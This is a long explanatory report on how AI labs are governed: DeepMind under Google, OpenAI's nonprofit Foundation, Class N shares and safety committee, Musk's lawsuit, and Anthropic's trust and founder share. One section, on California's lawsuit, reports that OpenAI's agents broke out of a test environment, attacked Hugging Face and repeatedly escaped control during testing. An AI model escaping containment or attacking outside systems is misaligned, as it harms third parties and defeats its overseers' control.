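Google DeepMind has its own safety bodies. Its *Responsibility & Safety*, which predates the August changes, describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews research and projects against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Two of the unit's executives chaired the council, and Legg led a separate AGI Safety Council. Although experts inside the lab may well spot dangers that an outside board would miss, they work for the company whose decisions they review and apply principles that Google writes.

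Google has already changed those principles. In 2018, after its staff protested against a military contract, it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, tried to stop the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he says he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says the proposal then sat unattended until Google signed. He doesn't quote most of the private conversations behind his account, so readers can't check those parts. Even if Hassabis had supported the proposal, Google could have signed the deal without him.

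More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider. In May some of DeepMind's London staff began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. A union could bargain with Google over its treatment of staff who object to military work, and perhaps over other matters. It would have no seat on the board and no power over DeepMind's articles of association.

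The Pentagon deal is limited evidence against subsidiaries, because OpenAI signed a similar agreement without having a parent company of this kind. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. An independent DeepMind could have made either choice.

### Whether a subsidiary can win independence after a sale

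DeepMind's history can be read as showing that founders can't win legal independence once they have sold their company. Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson* summarizes her book on Hassabis and Sam Altman as an account of how corporate interests "corralled" two men with a vision of a world-altering technology and turned it into a commercial product.

DeepMind's founders failed to win legal independence even though they had a famous lab, a loyal staff, a sympathetic boss in Google's co-founder Larry Page and, by Mallaby's account, at least one billionaire willing to back them. They had no legal way to force a change on an unwilling owner, and most founders who sell a lab will have less to bargain with.

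Google's refusal does not mean that every parent would refuse. Parents regularly give up subsidiaries when they expect their shareholders to gain, as Panhandle did with Anadarko in 1986 and Unilever did with its ice cream business in 2025. But neither business was central to its parent's future, and both ended up with ordinary shareholders who expected a return. DeepMind's founders wanted Google to give up a lab it considered essential and put it under a body that would pay no dividends.

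Researchers have found it easier to leave DeepMind than to change its structure. When Hassabis changed jobs, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues announced that they were leaving to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Google will invest in the company and supply its cloud computing. According to Axios, Dean told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google was apparently willing to invest in such a company when doing so did not mean giving up Gemini or the rest of DeepMind.

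### What DeepMind gained from staying

Hassabis may still have got more from Google than independence could have given him. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reported Mallaby's view that the sale gave DeepMind a parent with a huge and steady income, which OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for. Mallaby was surprised by how effectively "Google plus Demis" had fought back against OpenAI, whose leaders declared an emergency at the end of 2025 because of Gemini's progress.

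DeepMind's growth supports this. Its staff costs rose fivefold between 2017 and 2024, and it never had to ask outside investors for the money. The merger with Google Brain also gave Hassabis influence over AI products that reach billions of people. If he had left in 2017 with $5 billion in pledges, Google would still have had Brain, and he might have spent the next decade competing with it, with no say in what it released.

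By August 2026 the advantage looked less certain. Google had repeatedly missed deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and according to Nolan, its best available model ranked behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic and several others on one independent index. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that several top researchers had left for competing labs. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised enough money to compete without becoming wholly owned subsidiaries, although they had to give investors large stakes.

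Hassabis's influence also came from his job, and Google decided how much he had. As chief executive of the unit, he could set research priorities and argue with Pichai about safety, but he could not appoint directors who would outlast him or stop Google from changing its principles. Kavukcuoglu told staff in August that the mission to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit "does not change". He also told them to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". If those aims conflict, Pichai can decide between them.

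## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

DeepMind's founders wanted Google to put their lab under a body that paid no dividends. OpenAI began as one, and it has kept a nonprofit in charge through two reorganisations while taking billions of dollars from investors. The nonprofit now appoints the directors of the company, which is valued at more than $800 billion, and can stop it from releasing a model, but has found these powers hard to use.

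### Whom a charity's directors serve

OpenAI's founders set it up in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonstock corporation, according to the certificate in its charity registration (OpenAI, 2017). *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners against the lab's later restructuring, quotes the corporation's charitable purpose, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and not to serve "the private gain of any person".

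Like other directors, a charity's directors owe duties of care and loyalty, but they owe them to the charity's purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case about a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that they have a special duty to advance the charity's goals and protect its assets. They have no shareholders to balance against the mission, so if they think delaying an AI model is best for humanity, they can give up the profit without justifying the decision to investors.

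The law also requires a charity to use its assets for its purpose. A charity can't pay its profits to its directors, and if it closes, its remaining assets must go to other charitable uses. It may sell what it owns, but the price must be fair and the proceeds must serve the same purpose. If a charity sold research worth $10 billion to a private company for $4 billion, the company's shareholders would gain $6 billion that belonged to the charity.

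These rules leave the directors a lot of discretion. Courts defer to a charity's directors much as they do to a company's, and "benefits all of humanity" could describe either releasing a powerful model to everyone or withholding it.

### The attorney general as enforcer

Members of the public and most donors normally can't sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. A state attorney general does it for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charities, including those from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI therefore answers to both states, and neither attorney general needs a 2% ownership stake to sue it.

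Attorneys general are usually elected, though, and voters may want something other than what the charity was founded for. In 2002 a trust for a Pennsylvania school for needy children planned to sell its controlling stake in Hershey, the chocolate company. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, objected that the sale would hurt the local community. He won an injunction, and the trustees dropped the sale.

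In a 2008 article, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff studied Hershey's share price, adjusting for movements in the wider market. They found that it rose by more than 25% when the trustees announced the planned sale and fell by nearly 12% when they dropped it. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The schoolchildren's trust was the largest shareholder, so the attorney general had probably made it poorer to protect the town.

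Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, faced a similar temptation with OpenAI. When he ended his review of its restructuring, he listed among his achievements a promise that the company would stay in the state (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). That promise benefits Californians, but it is hard to see how it helps the rest of humanity.

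### Why a nonprofit can't merge with a PBC

Section 363 of the Delaware Code bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC. It also bars a nonprofit from any merger that adds a PBC's public benefit clause to the surviving company's charter. Without the second rule, a nonprofit could merge with an ordinary company and make the surviving company a PBC in the same step.

The section gives no reason for the ban, but the restrictions on charitable assets suggest one. In a merger, the surviving company takes over everything the other one owned. If a charity with $10 billion merged into a PBC, the money would pass to directors who must weigh shareholders' returns and may pay dividends. The money would lose its protection even if the PBC copied the charity's mission word for word into its own charter. The attorney general would also no longer have that charity to supervise.

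A charity may own shares in a public benefit corporation (PBC) or sell assets to one for a fair price. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring fits within these limits because it turned the for-profit subsidiary into a PBC and left the nonprofit above it as a separate charity.

### The capped-profit partnership of 2019

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019 as a limited partnership, in which investors put in money and share the profits while a general partner makes the decisions. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, so investors had no vote on who ran OpenAI.

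OpenAI warned investors that the partnership might never make a profit and that its duty to the mission came before any duty to make one. In its investment documents, it advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and cautioned that it might be difficult to know what role money would play once AGI existed.

OpenAI capped its first investors' profits at 100 times what they had put in and said it expected lower multiples for later rounds. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If their share of the profits would otherwise have been $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

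Until investors reached the cap, it did little to change their incentives. An investor who has received $50 million and can receive $950 million more wants OpenAI to make money as much as any other shareholder does. The cap was meant for the case in which OpenAI built AGI and became far richer than any company in history. Most of the gains would then belong to humanity through the nonprofit.

The partnership also gave the nonprofit two powers over AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft, which became OpenAI's main investor, received rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have kept AGI off the market even if Microsoft objected.

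### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six members, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, voted to remove Altman from his job and the board, and to remove Greg Brockman as chair.

OpenAI's board used ordinary powers to dismiss the chief executive, and the bylaws also let a majority of directors remove another director. Because the nonprofit controlled the for-profit arm, the dismissal took effect there too. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

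Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept. Many employees also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. If all the signatories had left, the nonprofit would have kept full legal control of a company with almost no staff, while Microsoft continued the same research with fewer restrictions.

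The directors agreed to reverse their own decision, although no court or investor had overruled them, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company.

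Better preparation might have helped the directors, who gave staff almost no explanation and had no successor the staff would accept. But they would still have depended on the employees' willingness to stay and on Microsoft's computers, and a charity's legal powers cannot secure either. At DeepMind, legal control had prevailed over the staff's loyalty to the founders, partly because Google also owned the computers.

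### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give the nonprofit a much smaller role. A new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hold a minority of its shares and spend the money on health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had started a review in October after news of the plan came out.

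Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, many of them in a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI, petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. They objected that the company was taking value that belonged to the public. OpenAI replied in May in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

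Ten days before that reply, OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta for the change. The campaigners were still unhappy because directors of a PBC must balance the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the old company's operating agreement had put the mission above everything else. The PBC's directors would have no such duty unless the charter imposed it.

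The attorneys general took up that objection, but only in part. The table compares the three arrangements, following the campaigners' own comparison.

| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission override profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Who chooses the directors of the business? | The nonprofit, which managed the business | Shareholders | The nonprofit |
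| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The PBC | The PBC, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

### Who owns OpenAI now

When the recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

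The Foundation gave up the profits above the caps in exchange. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps or the terms of the warrant, so it is hard to tell whether this was a good trade. Suppose the old caps had limited everyone else to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, the Foundation's old stake of 2% would be worth $10 billion and its new one $130 billion. At $5 trillion, the old arrangement would give the Foundation $4 trillion and the new one $1.3 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. The new arrangement makes the Foundation much richer if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but probably poorer if profits far exceed the caps, which is the case the caps were designed for.

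Under its new terms, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, but it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Not For Private Gain says Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, so the nonprofit can no longer keep AGI off the market. Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's lawyers, called the end of exclusive nonprofit control over AGI a "poignant loss" in an interview with 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, but he thought the outcome was far better than the original plan.

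### The Class N shares

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock called Class N, and it would have the same control with 5% of the equity. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control", but the 74% is the other owners' share of the equity.

The terms appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the recapitalisation. As holder of the Class N shares, the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell the company or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote for directors. It needs the same approval for any change that would particularly harm the Class N shares, "including by way of merger". That phrase closes the gap that the Delaware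 court found in *Warner v. Chris-Craft*, where holders of one class of shares had no vote on a merger that would eliminate those shares.

The memorandum calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole", but not its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain traces the omission to the PBC's charter, which also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

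If every share had one vote, Microsoft and the other investors would together have 74% of the votes at closing, more than the two-thirds needed to remove directors. Nearly all of them would have to agree, since the Foundation could block a removal with the support of shareholders holding another 7.4%. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. If investors removed three directors from a board of nine for delaying a model, the Foundation could appoint three others who also favored the delay. Still, directors who want to keep their jobs have a reason to avoid displeasing investors.

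Everything above applies only while the Foundation holds the Class N shares, and under the memorandum the decision to relinquish them, "if ever", belongs to its own board. The Foundation would have to give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a cut in the Class N rights. Bonta has no veto, but he could use that time to study the change and go to court if he thought the directors were betraying the charity.

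### The rule for safety decisions

The memorandum's most unusual term, in its eighth paragraph, requires the PBC's directors to decide safety and security issues based on the mission alone, without weighing shareholders' returns. The rule is in the PBC's charter, and the Delaware Department of Justice also made it a condition.

In the earlier example, delaying an AI model would cost $2 billion in profit. An ordinary PBC's directors could take that loss into account, but OpenAI's charter would require its directors to ignore it. A shareholder who sued them over the lost profit would therefore be suing them for following the charter.

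The rule excludes one reason for releasing a model, but it doesn't require a delay. A director could still argue that the model would help doctors save lives, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of more reckless competitors if it wants AGI to go well. A director could even cite the $2 billion by arguing that it would pay for safety research. OpenAI's mission is so broad that directors who favour a release can usually use it to justify one.

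The rule also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. The campaigners regret that the phrase doesn't clearly cover lobbying, for instance, where a company might oppose a safety law because the law would be expensive. The rule may also conflict with section 365(a), which requires the directors of every PBC to balance three interests. The memorandum relies on section 141(a), which lets a charter change how a board manages the company, but no court seems to have decided whether that section lets a charter remove the balancing requirement.

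The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee enforces the rule from outside the PBC. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require safety measures or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right", but OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

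The PBC must also publish a report on its mission every year, which Delaware law doesn't require. It must provide the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about it.

### One set of directors on two boards

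At the recapitalisation, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the PBC's meetings without a vote. OpenAI said the overlap was "to avoid fragmented governance".

The overlap between the boards weakens almost every power the Foundation has. As Foundation directors, the seven people who sit on both boards are supposed to serve only the mission and replace the PBC's directors if those directors neglect it, but they would be replacing themselves. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their different duties in the two roles, partly from the PBC's own compliance officer. It also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board.

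Robert Weissman, a critic of the deal, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit had tried to do so in 2023 but failed. CalMatters asked OpenAI what would preserve the Foundation's independence and got no response (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

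Kolter has since given some evidence against Weissman's view. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information had delayed a release. He recalled no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging, though nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for what the company can easily give.

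The campaigners also found that the Foundation had hired staff to make grants but had no chief executive and no known staff to oversee the PBC. By September 2026 it had not named a second separate director. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although the attorneys general had insisted on a much larger role for it.

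Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies how organisations answer for their missions, made a different objection in Fortune. OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission in its tax filings, and he took this as a sign that profits now came before safety. But a tax form doesn't change a charity's legal purpose, and OpenAI's has stayed the same. The staffing of the safety committee is a better guide to OpenAI's priorities.

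### Foundations that own companies in Denmark

For decades, foundations have controlled large businesses in northern Europe, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Research found that such companies were at least as profitable as similar ones with ordinary owners, which surprised many economists. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen then tried to find out why, using data on 113 Danish companies and the foundations that own them.

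Hansmann and Thomsen built an index of "managerial distance", which measured how separate each foundation was from its company's management. A foundation that shared most of its directors with the company would score low. Companies whose foundations scored higher tended to perform better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance lets a foundation's board judge the company as an owner would, without defending decisions it made itself.

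OpenAI's two boards would score badly on any such index. But the study measured profit, so it suggests only that distance makes foundations better at supervising a business. A reasonable guess is that distance would also help them supervise safety. The study also can't rule out that successful companies tend to set up more elaborate structures.

Danish foundations are an imperfect guide in another way, since their purposes often include keeping the company strong. In October 2025 the foundation behind Novo Nordisk, which held roughly 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes, pushed out the company's chair and all its independent directors because it thought they had responded too slowly to competition in weight-loss drugs. A foundation with a stake about the size of OpenAI's can evidently replace a board. But this foundation wanted to make the company more competitive, so investors had less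 reason to resist than if it had wanted to slow the company down.

The OpenAI Foundation has some reason to think like Novo's foundation. Nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock, and its warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce the charity's purpose himself by suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a for-profit business on his donations. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring, and make the defendants pay the nonprofit. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) puts the sum he sought at more than $130 billion, while CBS News' *Jury unanimously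 dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts it at $150 billion.

A donor can't usually sue over how a charity uses an ordinary gift, so Musk needed to show that his $38 million came with conditions. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had never required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and had himself pushed for a for-profit company, including one inside Tesla. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had made the nonprofit much richer.

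On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide the merits of his claims. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports time limits of three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024, so these claims had to rest on harm after August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury found that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and said substantial evidence supported it.

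After the verdict, each side claimed something the court had not found. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said that OpenAI "has been and will continue to be faithful" to its mission. Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and insisted that there was no question the defendants had stolen a charity.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal International Business Times reported that summer is in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.

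His defeat does not prevent the attorneys general from acting. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and Bonta's memorandum expressly leaves other litigation unaffected. But his defeat shows how little a donor can do, since even OpenAI's largest early donor, with ample money for lawyers, couldn't get a ruling on whether the charity had kept to its purpose.

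### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was the first serious test of the safety terms that the attorneys general had negotiated nine months earlier. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.

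It isn't known whether anyone told the safety committee about these warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have helped because the models were still in testing. It could have demanded stricter tests under its wider power to require safety measures, but its members are part-time directors and would have needed someone to tell them about the problem.

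Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

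On 16 November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. Under the 2025 memorandum, senior PBC staff were supposed to be available to meet his office every quarter and keep it informed, but if his account is right, those meetings did little to inform it.

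OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incident, including publishing independent reports. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself had called the attack a "warning shot". No court has ruled on the allegations.

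Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, as International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. Neither claim relies on charity law, and he could bring both against a company with no mission. They may be easier to win than a claim that the Foundation's directors breached their duty, because courts give directors discretion. To prove a nuisance, he has to show that OpenAI's testing unreasonably endangered the public.

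Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the PBC would owe $200,000, a negligible amount for the company. An order to change how it tests models or to hand over profits would affect it much more. The Foundation would have to pay any penalty against it out of charitable money, which Bonta also has a duty to protect.

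### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI intends to list its shares. In May 2026 CBS News expected a listing later that year, but by September Not For Private Gain cited reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner. Once OpenAI is listed, shareholders with much smaller stakes could sue over the balancing requirement.

It would also dilute the Foundation. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to a third of its existing ones, the Foundation's 26% would fall to 19.5%. To stop investors from removing a director, it would then need support from other shareholders with nearly 14% of the votes, about twice as much as before. The power of the Class N shares wouldn't change, since it doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares exist.

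The campaigners want OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the listing. New investors might pay more for shares in a company whose safety committee couldn't block a product. The Foundation would have to approve any such change and give Bonta notice, and almost all the directors who voted on it would also sit on the board of the company selling the shares.

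## A trust that elects directors at Anthropic

Anthropic has no parent company or controlling charity. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020, started the lab the following year and made it a public benefit corporation. In 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they don't sit on its board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company the foundation controls.

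When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave the founders a special share of their own. The founders and the trust now divide control of the board, and outside investors have very little control over it.

### The public benefit and the five share classes

Anthropic's charter commits it "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. In the same article, Fisch, who had earlier criticised vague PBC purposes, said that what counts as socially responsible AI is "just really contestable". Anthropic's directors pursue the charter's public benefit under the usual balancing requirement. OpenAI's charter goes further, requiring directors to ignore shareholders' returns when making safety decisions.

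Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. The table combines descriptions of its share classes from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the filing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
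| N | Google, Amazon and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None on general matters, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes certain directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few special matters | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares are an ordinary investment without the usual vote, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, which let the Foundation appoint directors. Anthropic's Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

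Google and Amazon also have influence because they supply much of Anthropic's computing power. Neither company can outvote Anthropic's founders, but Anthropic would find it hard to ignore either one. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's.

### The founders' share

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company with seven members: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can decide. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

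Issuing more shares does not reduce the founders' voting power. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, each would carry half as much of the vote, while the Class F share would still carry 50.1%. The founders' voting power also does not depend on how much of the company they own, whereas Musk's control of SpaceX depends on his keeping enough Class B shares.

The seven founders together also held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, counting some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares carry ordinary votes on top of the 50.1%. The founders' stakes are almost equal, so none of them dominates in wealth or votes.

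If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, the Class F share generally follows the Class A vote (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Suppose three founders support a board candidate, three oppose her and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour her, 60% of the Class F votes would too, and she would win, as she would if the Class F share did not exist. Outside investors can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are divided.

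Anthropic says it made the arrangement because the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The arrangement also makes an unwanted merger or takeover more difficult. A PBC's directors can already refuse a high bid from a buyer they don't trust with the mission. The Class F share also stops a buyer from winning general votes alone by buying Class A shares.

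### The trustees

The trust has five seats. Four were filled by 21 October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Neil Buddy Shah, its chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs was Harvard's dean of science.

Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of these four trustees built his reputation in AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's complaint that the trust looks like a body for good governance in general. They could consult specialists, but only if they recognised that they needed advice.

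The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But the trust is supposed to be independent of management, and barring trustees from going straight to work for management would help protect that independence.

Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, as Ben & Jerry's independent directors did. There may be other rules, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the trust had published the trust agreement by early October. The public has no right to enforce the agreement, but Anthropic has said that the company can, and that groups of shareholders can if they have held a large enough stake for long enough.

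### Who chooses the seven directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust's single Class T share lets it elect and remove "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) attributes four directors to the trust and three to the founders.

According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors by itself, and the other shareholders elect three more in votes that the founders decide with their 50.1%. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

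These accounts are compatible if the seventh director counts as one of the trust's four but needs the committee's approval. Mowshowitz also calls one of the Class T seats "trickier" than the rest. So the trust has the right to propose a majority of the board but needs the committee's approval to install it.

The old arrangement, which loops described in October, was simpler and better for the trust.

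| Who chooses | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholders | 2: Dario and Daniela Amodei | 3, with the founders holding most of the votes |
| Holders of preferred shares, a class for earlier investors | 1: Yasmin Razavi | None |
| The trust alone | 4: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and a vacant seat | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | None | 1 |

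The trust had not made full use of its stronger position. Its fourth director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and by early October it had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

#### A dispute over a new model

Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to delay a model for six months and the founders want to release it now. The trust can count on three votes because it can replace any of the three directors it elects. The founders have the same power over the three they elect. The seventh director would decide, and neither side alone could remove that person.

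If the seventh seat were empty, the board would be split three to three. The nominating committee could leave it empty by rejecting the trust's nominees. If the new charter lets the chief executive break ties, as the old one did, the founders would gain from a vacancy.

The trust could not order the delay itself. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It also can't dismiss the chief executive directly. The old charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gave the trustees time to act through their directors. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release on its own.

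Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. Trustees who disagree with the directors have to go to the trouble of removing them, and "they may not be able to remove a majority". Gadinis had earlier argued in Fortune that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery" (*Berkeley Law professor*, 2026).

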